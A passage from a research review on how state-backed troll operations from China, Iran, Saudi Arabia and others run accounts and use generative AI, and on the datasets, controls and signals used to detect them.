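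Spamouflage still relies heavily on repetition. On April 14 and 15, 2026, Graphika found 68 accounts and channels on six platforms sharing the same AI-generated video, which showed Donald Trump possessed by a comic-book monster in the form of Jeffrey Epstein. The operators were reusing someone else's video, with watermarks that led back to an Instagram creator and a Chinese military blogger. The operation also goes after much smaller targets, as DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes.

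Other Chinese accounts have become more lifelike. Zhang writes that in 2024 Microsoft reported China-linked personas that posed as conservative and progressive American voters, talked to real users and created groups around shared interests. The contractor that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had its staff pose as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. One of its work reports recommended building trustworthy Facebook personas that post about daily life and current affairs.

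OpenAI did not attribute the contractor's work to Spamouflage, so it is unclear how much of this belongs to that network. Plans for lifelike personas also don't always lead to lifelike accounts. In a second Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time, many of the X accounts had few or no followers and only a few posts.

Iranian operators posed as invented journalists to write for news sites as well as social media. They had ChatGPT revise their articles and write cover letters to editors, then offered the articles to small and medium-sized online outlets around the world. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) puts the total at nearly 100 articles. The operation also generated social media comments that accused the United States of aggression, cast Iran as a defiant victim and warned that Israel could not be trusted as an ally, according to i24NEWS's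 *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). A troll classifier could be applied to the comments, but it would not normally be applied to the articles, which appeared on real outlets' websites.

### How they time and coordinate posts

The Saudi archive shows the clearest change in coordination. Vargas and colleagues built a separate coordination network for each day and each kind of behavior, linking accounts that posted the same text, link or hashtag within a minute of each other. For most of 2018, Saudi accounts posted identical tweets. They then switched to coordinating mainly by sharing links and hashtags. A detector that linked accounts only by identical text would have worked on this campaign for months and then missed much of it, even though the operator was the same.

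The Saudi operator may have been trying to avoid detection, since identical tweets are easy to spot, but the archive contains no evidence of motive. The amount of link sharing is also uncertain because many links in the archive are shortened, so the researchers might not be able to tell when two accounts shared the same page.

The Turkish campaign used a steady mix of coordinated behavior throughout its life, so older examples should have remained useful for longer than the Saudi ones, at least until its removal.

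Saeed and colleagues found that Venezuelan campaigns disclosed in January and June 2019 sent almost all their messages through scheduling tools, such as Hootsuite and TweetDeck, which publish posts at preset times. The evidence for heavy retweeting is narrower. In one January campaign, 4,061 of the 4,783 messages from one posting app were retweets or replies, but the campaign had 1,196 accounts, so the app sent only about four messages per account.

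Heavy retweeting is also an unreliable sign of a troll. Retweets made up as much as 78% of all messages in some campaigns. But they made up 16% of the average troll account's messages, compared with 31% for ordinary users.

Scheduling was common elsewhere too. On average, scheduling tools sent 30% of a campaign's messages, with a campaign of 33 accounts weighted the same as one of several thousand. The tools sent 15.6 million of the more than 200 million messages in the data, or less than 8%, so some of the largest campaigns must have used them much less. Businesses also schedule their posts, so a classifier that relied on scheduling alone would flag many of them.

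A more unusual habit was posting through imitation apps, whose names differed from the official ones by a misspelling or a space. One imitation of "Twitter for Android" sent 106,636 tweets. Outsiders can no longer use this signal because X has removed the app's name from its public data.

Tian and Rizoiu found that Chinese accounts were active on Twitter during an increasingly narrow range of hours up to 2019. More recent evidence about their timing comes from isolated episodes. In one, OpenAI saw accounts from two related groups quote the same tweet within a few hours. The one-minute limit that Vargas and colleagues used would not have linked all of these accounts, but a limit of several hours would also link many unrelated users reacting to the same news.

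The main recent clue for Iran is that the network posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026. This is a weak signal because ordinary users also post more during a war.

### How they respond to removal

Chinese operators have replaced lost accounts in very large numbers. Zhang recounts that in August 2019 Twitter identified 936 accounts at the core of an operation against the Hong Kong protests, along with a spam network of about 200,000 accounts, many of which it suspended before they became very active. In 2020 Twitter disclosed the 23,750 accounts in the Hong Kong campaign and about 150,000 more that amplified them. Google had closed more than 100,000 Spamouflage accounts by January 2023. Meta removed thousands more that August and linked the network to Chinese law enforcement, but the network was still active in 2026.

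Some Chinese operators also plan for removal in advance. In its work reports, the contractor discussed creating backup accounts and keeping different accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect coordination. This is direct evidence of intent to evade detection, but it comes from one contractor and doesn't show whether the measures worked.

The latest large removal, X's action against about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, became public on August 27, 2026. X said that its safety team had investigated the accounts and that it had suspended those that broke its authenticity rules, but it did not say how the team found the accounts or how many it suspended. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X also gave no details about who ran the accounts, how they were tied to China or how many people they reached.

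The 200 or so accounts that posted about AI and energy policy complained about household electricity bills and shared cartoons of data center owners getting rich. These posts resembled the material OpenAI had described in June. It is not known whether X and OpenAI found the same operation or whether OpenAI's findings helped X.

The removal may have covered only a small share of the available accounts. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that the Chinese government had 5 to 10 million accounts registered before X restricted sign-ups, and used them to flood search results with pornography during political unrest. If Bier's estimate is right and the 200,000 accounts were among these, X found 2% to 4% of them. Such accounts can also sit idle for years, so a classifier has almost no activity to examine until the operator starts using them.

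Iranian operators have also returned, in smaller numbers. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes more than a dozen fake personas on X, one on Instagram and five websites with AI-generated articles. A few months later, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported new activity by STORM-2035 and by another Iranian operation that the company had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI banned five ChatGPT accounts, which had generated a small number of tweets and articles. One of the seven invented journalists of 2026, "Michael Harrison", had already been exposed in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, but it is unclear whether the operators kept using the name afterward.

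The Saudi, Turkish and Venezuelan archives end when Twitter removed the accounts. In June 2019, Twitter disclosed another 33 Venezuelan accounts, five months after disclosing two much larger groups. The 33 accounts could have been replacements, or older accounts that Twitter missed the first time.

### What generative AI has changed

Generative AI has made it much easier to write in a foreign language. The Chinese operators prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. The Iranian operators prompted it in Persian and received articles in English. Grammatical errors helped identify foreign trolls in the Internet Research Agency's time, but classifiers can no longer depend on them.

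Varied wording has also become easy to produce. Operators in the second Chinese case asked for large batches of short comments in a casual tone. If each account posts a different comment, a coordination network built on matching text will not link them. But varied wording does not prove that an operator used AI. OpenAI found related accounts posting many versions of a false story about stolen ChatGPT data, and the text did not appear to come from its models. People or another company's model could have written it.

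Images also take less work to make now. The Chinese contractor made comic strips about electricity prices and posted them next to links to real news stories. Operators also use chatbots to write progress reports and code that automates logins on several platforms. These two uses save labor but leave no trace in the public posts that outside researchers examine.

AI has done less to help these operations win an audience. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that the operations the company had disrupted by then mixed AI-generated and human material, and that AI did not solve their main problem, distribution. Operations struggled with distribution before this technology existed. DiResta recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes.

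The results were little better in 2026. Most of the posts that OpenAI linked to the second Chinese operation drew little or no visible response. Spamouflage's video got almost no attention except on Facebook, where the likes and comments came from 15 more accounts that were probably fake. A classifier that treats likes and comments as a sign of authenticity could therefore rate an operation's posts as more authentic because its own fake accounts had responded to them.

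Planting articles may be more effective than posting comments. Antoniuk reports that the Iranian journalists' work appeared in about a dozen outlets, while the operation's AI-written comments seemed to attract little attention. An article in a real outlet reaches that outlet's readers, so the operator doesn't have to build an audience.

All of these operations were caught, and an undetected one might have done better. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a case study of China's "cyber special operations", a strategy that emphasises Chinese open-weight models. Operators can run these models on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot monitor or block their use.

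### Shared suppliers or imitation

Campaigns from unrelated states could resemble one another because their operators bought from the same suppliers or because they copied each other. Some researchers suspect direct coordination between governments, but this is disputed.

The imitation apps are the best evidence for shared suppliers. Between 2013 and 2015, four campaigns used apps with the same altered version of the name "Twitter for Android". An operator only copying the idea would probably have chosen a slightly different name. Saeed and colleagues could not find the imitation apps in Google's or Apple's app store, and they suggest that somebody may have been selling such apps to governments.

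They also argue that only state-backed accounts used these apps, because the apps were almost absent from a random sample of tweets from 2022, but the apps were mainly used years earlier. In a sample from 2017, they found 2,696 accounts that had posted from the altered Android app, and their classifier flagged only 116 of them. Either the classifier missed most of the trolls or, more probably, the app had many other customers. This fits a commercial supplier well, but it means using the app does not prove a link to a state.

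The Bangladeshi account seller is a more recent example of such a supplier. One website linked to it is available in Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Spanish and several other languages, which suggests it has customers in several countries. However, Graphika connected the seller to only one state's operation, and most buyers of cheap Facebook accounts may be spammers or advertisers.

Imitation explains other similarities at least as well. Anyone can copy a stock advice message from a public post, and scheduling tools are ordinary products that an operator could choose without knowing what other states do. Backup accounts are an obvious precaution for anyone who expects to lose accounts. Four campaigns used the app "Moments Internal Auth" at around the same times between 2016 and 2019, but Moments was a Twitter feature for collecting tweets, so its availability could explain the timing.

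Shared suppliers therefore better explain exact technical matches, while imitation or convenience could explain most of the broader habits. A detector that looks for a supplier's traces could find several operations at once, but it would also flag the supplier's ordinary customers. The traces could also disappear from every operation when the supplier changed its product.

### The operators side by side

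"Thin" marks a finding that rests on a few accounts, a single episode or an indirect clue.

| Operator and period of evidence | How accounts are obtained | What they post | Timing and coordination | Response to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018–2026 | Made by police officers or contractors; bought from a seller (thin: three accounts) | Repetitive spam and borrowed videos; more lifelike personas since 2024 | Narrow daily hours by 2019; the same video on six platforms within two days in 2026 (thin) | Mass replacement; backup accounts planned by one contractor |
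| Iran, 2018–2026 | Invented personas, including seven journalists | Planted articles; AI-written comments; earlier posts on both sides of a religious divide (thin) | More posts after the 2026 war began (thin) | Two operations active again within about a year |
| Saudi Arabia, 2018–2019 | Possible use of follower markets (thin) | Domestic and geopolitical campaigns; stock advice | Identical tweets for most of 2018, then shared links and hashtags | Unknown |
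| Turkey, 2018–2019 | Unknown | Posts aimed at Turkey itself; topics unknown | Steady mix of coordinated behavior | Unknown |
| Venezuela, to 2019 | Unknown | Pro-government retweets (thin); stock advice | Almost everything scheduled in some campaigns; heavy retweeting from one app (thin) | 33 more accounts disclosed five months later (thin) |

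## Collecting labelled examples and ordinary users for comparison

Researchers take most of their known trolls from lists that social media companies published, but they choose the ordinary users for comparison themselves. Mistakes in either group can make a detector look much more accurate in testing than it would be in use.

### Where the labels come from

Twitter's first takedown archive, published in October 2018, contained 3,841 accounts that Twitter linked to the Internet Research Agency, 770 that it thought might come from Iran, and more than 10 million tweets. In December 2021, Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* reported a total of 37 datasets from 17 countries, with over 200 million tweets.

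Twitter then planned to reserve the fuller data for a group of approved researchers. It started the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium as a pilot in 2022 and opened it to applications that September, according to Reuters' *Twitter expands research group to study content moderation* (2022). Members received 15 datasets in August, according to Stanford's *Pro-Kremlin Twitter Network Takes Aim at Ukraine and COVID-19*. They received six more on October 26, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. DiResta writes that collaboration between platforms and researchers became "radioactive" within months of the purchase.

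The labels in these archives are Twitter's judgments, and some were wrong. Twitter later found that 228 of the 3,841 "Russian" accounts, about 6%, were more likely Venezuelan. It had made the mistake partly because both groups had used the same obscure phone provider to register. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that these accounts had created a false surge in the agency's activity in mid-2017. DFRLab studied the archive before this correction, so the drop in posting it found between the agency's first and second waves may be exaggerated.

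### From 944 Reddit accounts to 99

Reddit named 944 suspected Internet Research Agency accounts in its 2017 transparency report, which it published in April 2018. Schneider and colleagues could use only about a tenth of them:

- 797 accounts had no observable activity when the researchers retrieved the data, which left 147.
- Another 48 had fewer than 10 interactions, counting both their own posts and the responses they received, which left 99.

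Many of the accounts probably never did much. Gizmodo reported that 662 had zero karma, Reddit's score for upvotes and downvotes. But the number of accounts with recorded activity also depends on when or how the data were collected. Two earlier studies had posts from 335 of the accounts, so at least 188 of those had no activity in the later data. Posts may have disappeared from the archive that researchers use, or the teams may have searched differently.

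A detector that does well on the remaining 99 accounts may still miss trolls that post only a few times. The selection also affects tests of early detection. Schneider and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 91.4% using only the first three recorded steps of each account's activity, but every account in the test eventually had at least 10 interactions.

Reddit's list also included ordinary users' accounts. According to Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018), Reddit removed four accounts from the list within about a week. Three belonged to a digital artist in Omsk who had posted about a video game and growing roses. The fourth belonged to an American living in the country of Georgia, who had warned Twitter about one of the agency's hoaxes in 2014.

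The errors in Reddit's original list seem to have spread to Twitter. By May, Twitter had restricted nearly all of the 106 accounts whose usernames matched names on that list. When two companies name the same account, one may have copied the other. Later papers still start from 944 accounts, so they may have used the uncorrected list.

### How past detection shapes the labels

A company can label only the accounts it catches. If its investigators look for Russian internet addresses, its archive will mostly contain trolls that used them. A classifier trained on that archive learns whatever else those accounts had in common, such as their topics or posting hours. The archive will have few, if any, examples of trolls that hid their location, perhaps because their operator had adapted to avoid detection. If some of these trolls end up among the ordinary users collected for comparison, the classifier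 also learns to label similar accounts as ordinary.

The accounts that a platform misses also distort the test results. Suppose an operator runs 100 accounts and the platform catches 60. A detector flags 54 of those 60, but only 4 of the 40 that the platform missed. A researcher who knows only about the 60 reports a recall of 90%, but the true recall is 58%. If the 40 missed accounts are among the controls, the researcher also counts the 4 correct flags as false positives.

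These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that platforms miss trolls. DiResta reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China. Anyone sampling X users at the time could have picked these accounts as controls.

*TROLLMAGNIFIER* examined 53,763 Reddit accounts that had interacted with known trolls and flagged 1,248 as probable trolls. About two-thirds of these showed some further sign of being trolls, such as a later suspension, deleted posts or the same creation date as a known troll. Ordinary users delete posts too, so it is unclear how many of the 1,248 were trolls.

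Platforms can reinforce the bias when they extend their lists. In early 2019 Twitter added 418 accounts that it could not firmly attribute to the Internet Research Agency. Twitter explained in *Further research information operations* that most appeared to come from Russia and that much of their behavior resembled that of earlier agency accounts. A classifier trained on the first archive would probably do well on these 418, partly because Twitter used that resemblance to help select them.

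Testing a detector on labelled accounts from different kinds of investigation can help its developers notice what one platform's methods missed. The accounts in the Justice Department's 2024 bot farm case, for example, came from a criminal investigation as well as platform monitoring.

### Choosing ordinary users

Random users are the simplest controls, but they can differ from trolls in ways that have little to do with deception. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* compared Reddit's trolls with 1,000 random accounts from the communities where the trolls were most active. The random accounts had made 300 comments on average and the trolls 21, and the detector used the number of comments as one of its nine features. A classifier could score well in such a comparison by flagging accounts that rarely comment, then fail on a platform where many genuine users rarely comment.

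Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by matching each troll with an ordinary user who was similarly active. They repeated the experiment 25 times with different ordinary users, so the result did not depend on a single sample. But half of the accounts in each run were trolls, far more than on a real platform, so a detector's precision would be much higher in this test than in use.

Controls should also discuss subjects similar to the trolls', or the classifier may learn to detect politics instead of trolls. Alizadeh and colleagues combined random users with people who followed at least five American politicians. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), Seckin, Pote and colleagues matched topics more closely. For each of 26 campaigns, they looked for accounts that had used the same hashtags as the trolls on the same dates. They collected about 303,000 control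 accounts with over 13 million posts.

Even this careful method creates a difference between trolls and controls that a classifier could exploit. The dataset includes each troll's whole history, but at most 100 posts from each control account. In the Armenian campaign, 31 trolls have 72,960 posts, or about 2,350 each, while 1,767 controls have about 39 each. A classifier that just counted posts would appear to perform very well because of how the researchers collected the data. Seckin and colleagues suggest selecting trolls and controls that were active over matching periods.

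Matching topics by hashtag is also imperfect. In the median campaign, the controls used only 31% of the trolls' hashtags, and trolls that used no hashtags may have no suitable controls. Popular hashtags can also bring in spammers, whom the dataset labels as controls. If a detector correctly flagged a group of cryptocurrency spammers as coordinated, they would count as false positives.

The controls that are hardest to tell apart from trolls are people who coordinate for legitimate reasons. Vargas and colleagues used members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament as controls, along with academics and random users. Politicians promote the same messages as their colleagues, and their staff may schedule posts, so their activity can resemble an influence operation.

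The choice of controls made a large difference. The detector's best F1 was 0.98 when the test used campaigns and communities that were already in the training data, but 0.71 when it used a campaign and a community left out of training. Recall fell from about 98% to 88%, and precision fell from about 99% to 60% because the detector wrongly flagged more legitimate activity, sometimes during major political events.

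The campaign and the community were both new, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the fall. It does show that a good score with familiar controls is a poor guide to performance with unfamiliar ones. Anyone judging a detector needs its false positive rate for each group of controls, because a low average can hide frequent false alarms among politicians or activists.

### A dispute over coordination between states

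Control accounts can also change what researchers conclude about the operations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, analysed 23 operations and 84,262 accounts from Twitter's archives. They concluded that 13 states had deliberately coordinated with one another.

Their evidence was that trolls linked to one state had retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to trolls linked to another, and they assumed that all such contacts were coordinated. In 10 of the 13 states, this activity followed a substantially different timeline from contacts within the state's own operation, which they interpreted as a sign of a separate strategy.

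Contacts between different states' accounts were rare, however. The Cuban accounts made 6,649 of them in about 4.8 million tweets, or roughly 0.14%. Trolls who post about the same protest or election will sometimes retweet each other by chance, as genuine users do. Without ordinary users from the same conversations for comparison, we can't judge whether 6,649 is more than chance would produce.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added that comparison. They used 26 campaigns and control accounts that had discussed similar topics over the same period. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

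Suspiciousness = (contacts with the other state ÷ all the account's contacts) × (contacts with the other state ÷ all original posts by the other state)

If an account made 100 retweets, 5 of them from another state's operation that had written 1,000 posts, its score would be 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.00025. The score is higher when a fairly inactive account often retweets a small operation, which is less likely to happen by chance. The researchers also measured similarities, such as sharing the same links, and tested whether trolls from two states had higher values than the matching controls.

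The researchers ran 197 tests, and nine pointed toward coordination. The p-values for those nine ranged from 0.39 to 0.61, well above the usual 0.05 cutoff, so none was statistically significant. A simple count of contacts had suggested a link between the Qatari operation and the one run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but after comparison with controls, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

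This greatly weakens the 2023 claim, but does not prove that states never coordinate. Six of the original 13 states, including Turkey and Saudi Arabia, were missing from the newer data. The test also compares whole groups of accounts, so it could miss a few cooperating accounts among thousands of others. But the newer data included the two pairs that Wang and colleagues had studied most closely, Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran, and neither was among the nine.

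The measured strength of coordination also depends on how researchers define chance. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) found this by testing 26 labeled operations against four definitions, including one that allowed for each account's daily routine and another that allowed for many people reacting to the same viral post.

### What data researchers can get in 2026

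Researchers used to collect data on ordinary users for comparison through Twitter's free data service, which the company ended in 2023. Seckin and colleagues call the cost of collecting new data since then prohibitive. The change also made many older datasets less useful, because they contain only post IDs and researchers needed the service to retrieve the text.

The set of 26 campaigns is therefore especially useful. It includes each post's text, time and the app that sent it, so researchers don't need X's service. Seckin and colleagues replaced account names and links with codes to protect privacy. Researchers can still see when two accounts shared the same link, but they can't see where it led. They also can't look up an account to check whether X later suspended it.

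The main weakness of the available labels is their age. Twitter gave the consortium its October 2022 datasets about a month before ChatGPT was released, so these archives contain few, if any, posts written with current AI tools. For Reddit, Schneider and colleagues know of no source of account labels over time other than the 2017 report.

X released no dataset with its August 2026 announcement about suspected Chinese accounts, but Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, reconstructed some of the activity. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that most of the accounts Linvill checked had no engagement. Researchers can use such work to test a company's claims, but a classifier would still need the full list of accounts.

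European law may offer another way to get data. In *Twitter Alludes to Implementing Article 40, DSA (Data Access & Scrutiny)* (2022), ten Thije suggested that the consortium could be an early step toward the researcher access required by the EU's Digital Services Act. But access to public posts would mainly help researchers find ordinary users for comparison. To get new labels, researchers would also need platforms to disclose which accounts they had linked to a state.

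### Accusations from other users

Platforms may take months or years to confirm that an account is a troll, while other users may accuse it within minutes. In *Feeding the troll detection algorithm*, Achimescu and Sultanescu tested whether such accusations could serve as labels. They collected 209,742 reader comments posted on a large Romanian newspaper's website between January and October 2017 and looked for replies accusing someone of being a Russian troll.

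To find the accusations, two people read 2,118 comments from the first three months that contained relevant keywords. They agreed on 82% of the comments, and both identified 354 as accusations. A classifier trained on these examples then helped find 425 more in the later months, although only 55% of the comments it selected were real accusations.

The researchers trained a second classifier to predict which comments would attract an accusation. As controls, they used comments from people who had posted at least 100 times without being accused. The classifier reached an F1 between 0.81 and 0.86 when it could use details such as a comment's rating, but no more than 0.42 from the text alone. The most useful feature was a low rating from other readers.

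The classifier had therefore learned mainly to recognise unpopular comments. The newspaper was strongly pro-NATO and pro-EU, so a sincere critic of either might easily attract both downvotes and accusations. Accused users made up 3% of active users but wrote 35% of all comments, which suggests that people who post a lot are more likely to be accused. Real trolls could also exploit the method by accusing genuine users.

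There was no confirmed list of trolls, so the F1 score measures agreement with the accusers and cannot show how often they were right. Investigators can use accusations to decide where to look first, especially when a new operation appears. But accusations are too unreliable to use as troll labels without other evidence, such as login records or links to a known campaign.

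## Choosing signals from a single account

A detector that judges accounts one at a time can use three families of signal: what the account writes, its profile details and posting habits, and the sequence of its actions. All three have distinguished trolls from ordinary users well in tests on old archives. They differ less in accuracy than in what an operator would have to give up to change them, and a signal that operators can change without losing anything may not stay useful for long. Nobody has measured these losses directly, but we can estimate them roughly from the work each change would take.

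### What an account writes

Text is the easiest signal for an operator to change. Early text classifiers were very accurate against Russian trolls from the 2016 US election. In *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) measured F1 scores of 98.9% and 97.5% for two of them. These classifiers probably detected Russian speakers' misuse of small English words such as "the" and "of", a mistake that even fluent writers can make. An operator can now easily have a language model correct such mistakes.

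More recent text classifiers look for rhetoric instead of grammar. *X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds four small trained modules to a language model. One marks evaluative language, including whom a post praises or blames. Another judges whether the post contains propaganda, and a third identifies the technique, such as emotionally loaded words or attacks on reliable sources. The fourth learns directly from labeled trolls. The program combines their outputs and highlights the words that most influenced its decision, which helps a person check the decision.

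The program reached an F1 of 88.5% when fully trained on 358 trolls from two Russian campaigns and one Chinese campaign, 71.7% with five labeled examples, and 64.8% with none. The two lower scores are a better guide to how well it would detect a new campaign when few of the campaign's accounts are known.

The useful cues also differed by campaign. The program gave the most weight to propaganda techniques for a Russian campaign against NATO, but relied more on evaluative language for the Internet Research Agency. This difference is tentative because the agency's group contained only 31 trolls. If it is real, a classifier trained on one campaign will rely on the wrong rhetorical cues in another. The program also flagged an ordinary user who had written about "human civilization" and the balance of power between nations, apparently because it treated an interest in geopolitics as a sign of propaganda.

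Trolls may keep some rhetorical habits even when their topics change. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) examines nearly 20 years of comments on a South Korean news platform. Its classifier labels each comment by suspected foreign origin, moral emotion and target, then combines the labels for each account. The suspected trolls mainly expressed moral condemnation throughout this period and attacked politicians from both main camps. But ordinary commenters also condemn politicians, so moral condemnation would be a poor signal on its own.

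Detectors that rely on text can fail even when an operator isn't trying to evade them. Tian and Rizoiu trained detectors on Twitter and tested them on the Internet Research Agency's Reddit accounts. Text-based detectors had an AUC of 0.98 within one platform but only 0.81 across platforms. Models that used only the timing and type of each action scored between 0.90 and 0.94. The agency changed its topics for Reddit's audience more than it changed its working routine.

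### Account details and posting habits

Saeed and colleagues built the most detailed detector of this kind, a random forest that uses 45 features. A random forest combines many decision trees. Each tree classifies an account through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it has more than 1,000 followers, and the account gets the label that most trees assign it.

The researchers trained the forest on 500 Russian trolls and 500 ordinary accounts, then repeated the process with 500 Iranian trolls and averaged the results. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the accounts into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, until every part has served as the test. They also tried each group of features alone:

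| Group | Features | What they measure | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Account details | 10 | Age, followers, language, number of tweets, share of retweets and similar | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Timing | 24 | Share of tweets in each hour of the day | 92.9% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| Writing style | 8 | Length of words and sentences, punctuation, vocabulary | 90.0% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
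| Posting app | 3 | Number of apps; shares from official and imitation apps | 71.1% | 57.2% | 64.2% |
| All together | 45 | | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.8% |

The F1 scores for the separate groups match the ordinary average of precision and recall, not the harmonic mean. The two differ little except for the posting app, where the harmonic mean would be 63.4%.

The classifier performed almost as well with account details alone, since adding the other 35 features raised F1 by only 1.5 points. But some of that success may come from how Saeed and colleagues chose the accounts. Language was one of the features, and about 63% of the trolls across all the campaigns used English, compared with 27% of the ordinary users. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by flagging accounts that use English, which would be useless in an American political discussion. Saeed and colleagues tried to limit this problem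 by testing on campaigns with different shares of English speakers.

One of the two most important features also looks doubtful. Trolls apparently mentioned an average of nine other users per tweet, compared with 0.6 for ordinary users, yet the trolls' tweets averaged only 15 words. The trolls' tweets came from Twitter's archive and the ordinary users' tweets from its search service, so the two sources may have recorded mentions differently. Anyone who reuses these features should check that both groups' data come in the same form.

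Some signals are much easier for an operator to change than others. An operator can rewrite a profile description for free and, according to the Bangladeshi seller's price list, buy an older account for a dollar or two. Retweeting less would hurt the operation more because its messages would reach fewer people. Saeed and colleagues similarly argue that an operator who gave up scheduling tools would have to pay people to post by hand. This reasoning is plausible, but they did not test it on an operator trying to avoid their detector.

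They also argue that combining many features makes evasion harder, because an operator who hides one habit may still show others. This works best when each feature takes separate effort to change. A language model can alter several measures of writing style at once, so eight style features protect less than eight features that must be changed separately.

Posting hours seem to be among trolls' more durable habits. In Tian and Rizoiu's test, the hours when accounts were active explained most of the detector's success in moving from Twitter to Reddit. The number of posts was a much worse guide because trolls posted more than ordinary users on one platform and less on the other, so a detector that learned this pattern on one would have made systematic errors on the other.

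An operator can disguise working hours by hiring a night shift or scheduling posts. Outsiders could once detect scheduling from the name of the posting app, but X no longer shows it publicly. This also removed the weakest group of features in the table, although that group had identified some trolls that the other three missed. Saeed and colleagues did not test the remaining 42 features together, so it is unclear how many trolls outsiders would now miss.

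### What an account does next

A behavioral policy is a model of how likely an account is to take each action, given what has just happened to it. This signal is appealing because a troll can change its words in seconds, but joining conversations as a genuine user would takes sustained effort. Even the Russian bot farm's software generally avoided private conversations. AI agents that can hold long conversations in character should make this imitation easier, so the signal may not stay hard to fake.

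Ezzeddine and colleagues tried an early version on Twitter. They recorded whether an account tweeted, retweeted, interacted with someone or did nothing, along with any retweets, replies or mentions it received. A neural network classified stretches of up to 200 steps as troll or ordinary. An account's "Troll Score" was the share of its stretches that the network classified as troll.

The behavior-based method separated 342 Russian trolls from 1,981 ordinary users with an F1 of 89.7%. On 145 accounts from several countries' operations around the 2020 US election, its F1 was 81.6%. The two text classifiers scored higher on both datasets, reaching 90.9% and 89.2% on the 2020 accounts. The argument for using behavior was therefore that it might keep working for longer.

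The method depended on feedback from other users. When given only the account's own actions, the network recognised almost none of the trolls' stretches of activity. That dependence is a weakness if an operator uses its own fake accounts to reply and retweet, as some do.

Schneider and colleagues developed the idea for Reddit in 2026. Their method has five steps:

1. Put the account's posts and comments in order, together with the replies it received.
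2. Describe each point in this history as one of 12 states, such as having just started a thread or having just received a reply that disagrees.
3. Record which of six actions came next. The account could start a thread, comment directly on somebody's thread, wait for a reply, or reply to a comment in a way that agrees, disagrees or does neither.
4. For each state, divide the number of times each action followed by the total number of times the account was in that state.
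5. Give the resulting 72 frequencies, one for each pair of state and action, to a random forest.

The table below shows the calculation for an invented account with 20 steps, simplified to three states and four actions.

| What has just happened | Starts a thread | Comments on a thread | Replies to a comment | Waits | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The account started a thread | 6 (60%) | 2 (20%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (20%) | 10 |
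| The account commented on a thread | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (40%) | 5 |
| Someone replied to the account | 3 (60%) | 1 (20%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (20%) | 5 |

The last row shows the most suspicious behavior. Other users replied to this account five times, but it never answered them, and three times it started a new thread instead. A classifier would compare this pattern with the patterns of known trolls and ordinary users.

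The method still uses some text. A language model classifies each reply as agreeing or disagreeing, so errors in that model could affect the policy. The policy leaves out the exact time between actions, although it records when an account waits for a reply.

Simple counting gives unreliable frequencies for states that an account rarely reaches. Schneider and colleagues therefore tried two more elaborate ways to estimate the policy. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains one program to imitate the account and another to distinguish the imitation from the real history. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what rewards would explain the account's choices. For comparison, the researchers gave the random forest a general-purpose language model's numerical summary of each account's text.

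The data contained more than 38 million steps by 12,064 Reddit users between 2015 and 2018, 99 of them known trolls. Each run trained on two-thirds of the trolls and their matched ordinary users and tested on the rest, in rotation. The scores are median macro-F1:

| Method | First three actions | Whole history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy from simple counts | 91.4% | 93.9% |
| Policy from GAIL | 88.9% | 94.9% |
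| Policy from inverse reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Text | 74.2% | 91.2% |

The advantage over text was largest at the start of an account's history. Trolls often started several threads in quick succession, while ordinary users more often began by replying to someone. A platform could use this difference to detect trolls before they had written enough for a text classifier to work.

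On whole histories the lead was only 3.7 points, and part of it may come from tuning. GAIL's F1 ranged from about 90% to nearly 96% depending on its settings, and the researchers used these scores to choose the settings. The text method was also fairly basic, because they did not train its language model to recognise trolls. The 93.9% from simple counts is a safer estimate of how well policies can identify trolls, since that method had no such settings to tune.

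The order of an account's actions may matter less than one would expect from treating its behavior as a policy. After ten actions, the three policy methods scored between 89.5% and 90.2%. A much simpler method, which counted how often each action and each length of pause occurred, scored 89.8%. Once an account has at least ten actions, a classifier might do as well by measuring how often it starts threads, comments, replies and pauses.

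The choice of ordinary users could also have made the task easier. These users came from 15 communities about subjects such as news, politics and human rights, where people mostly talk to each other. The trolls also posted in places such as r/funny, where a genuine user might share pictures and rarely reply. A detector that treats starting new threads as a sign of a troll could wrongly flag such users.

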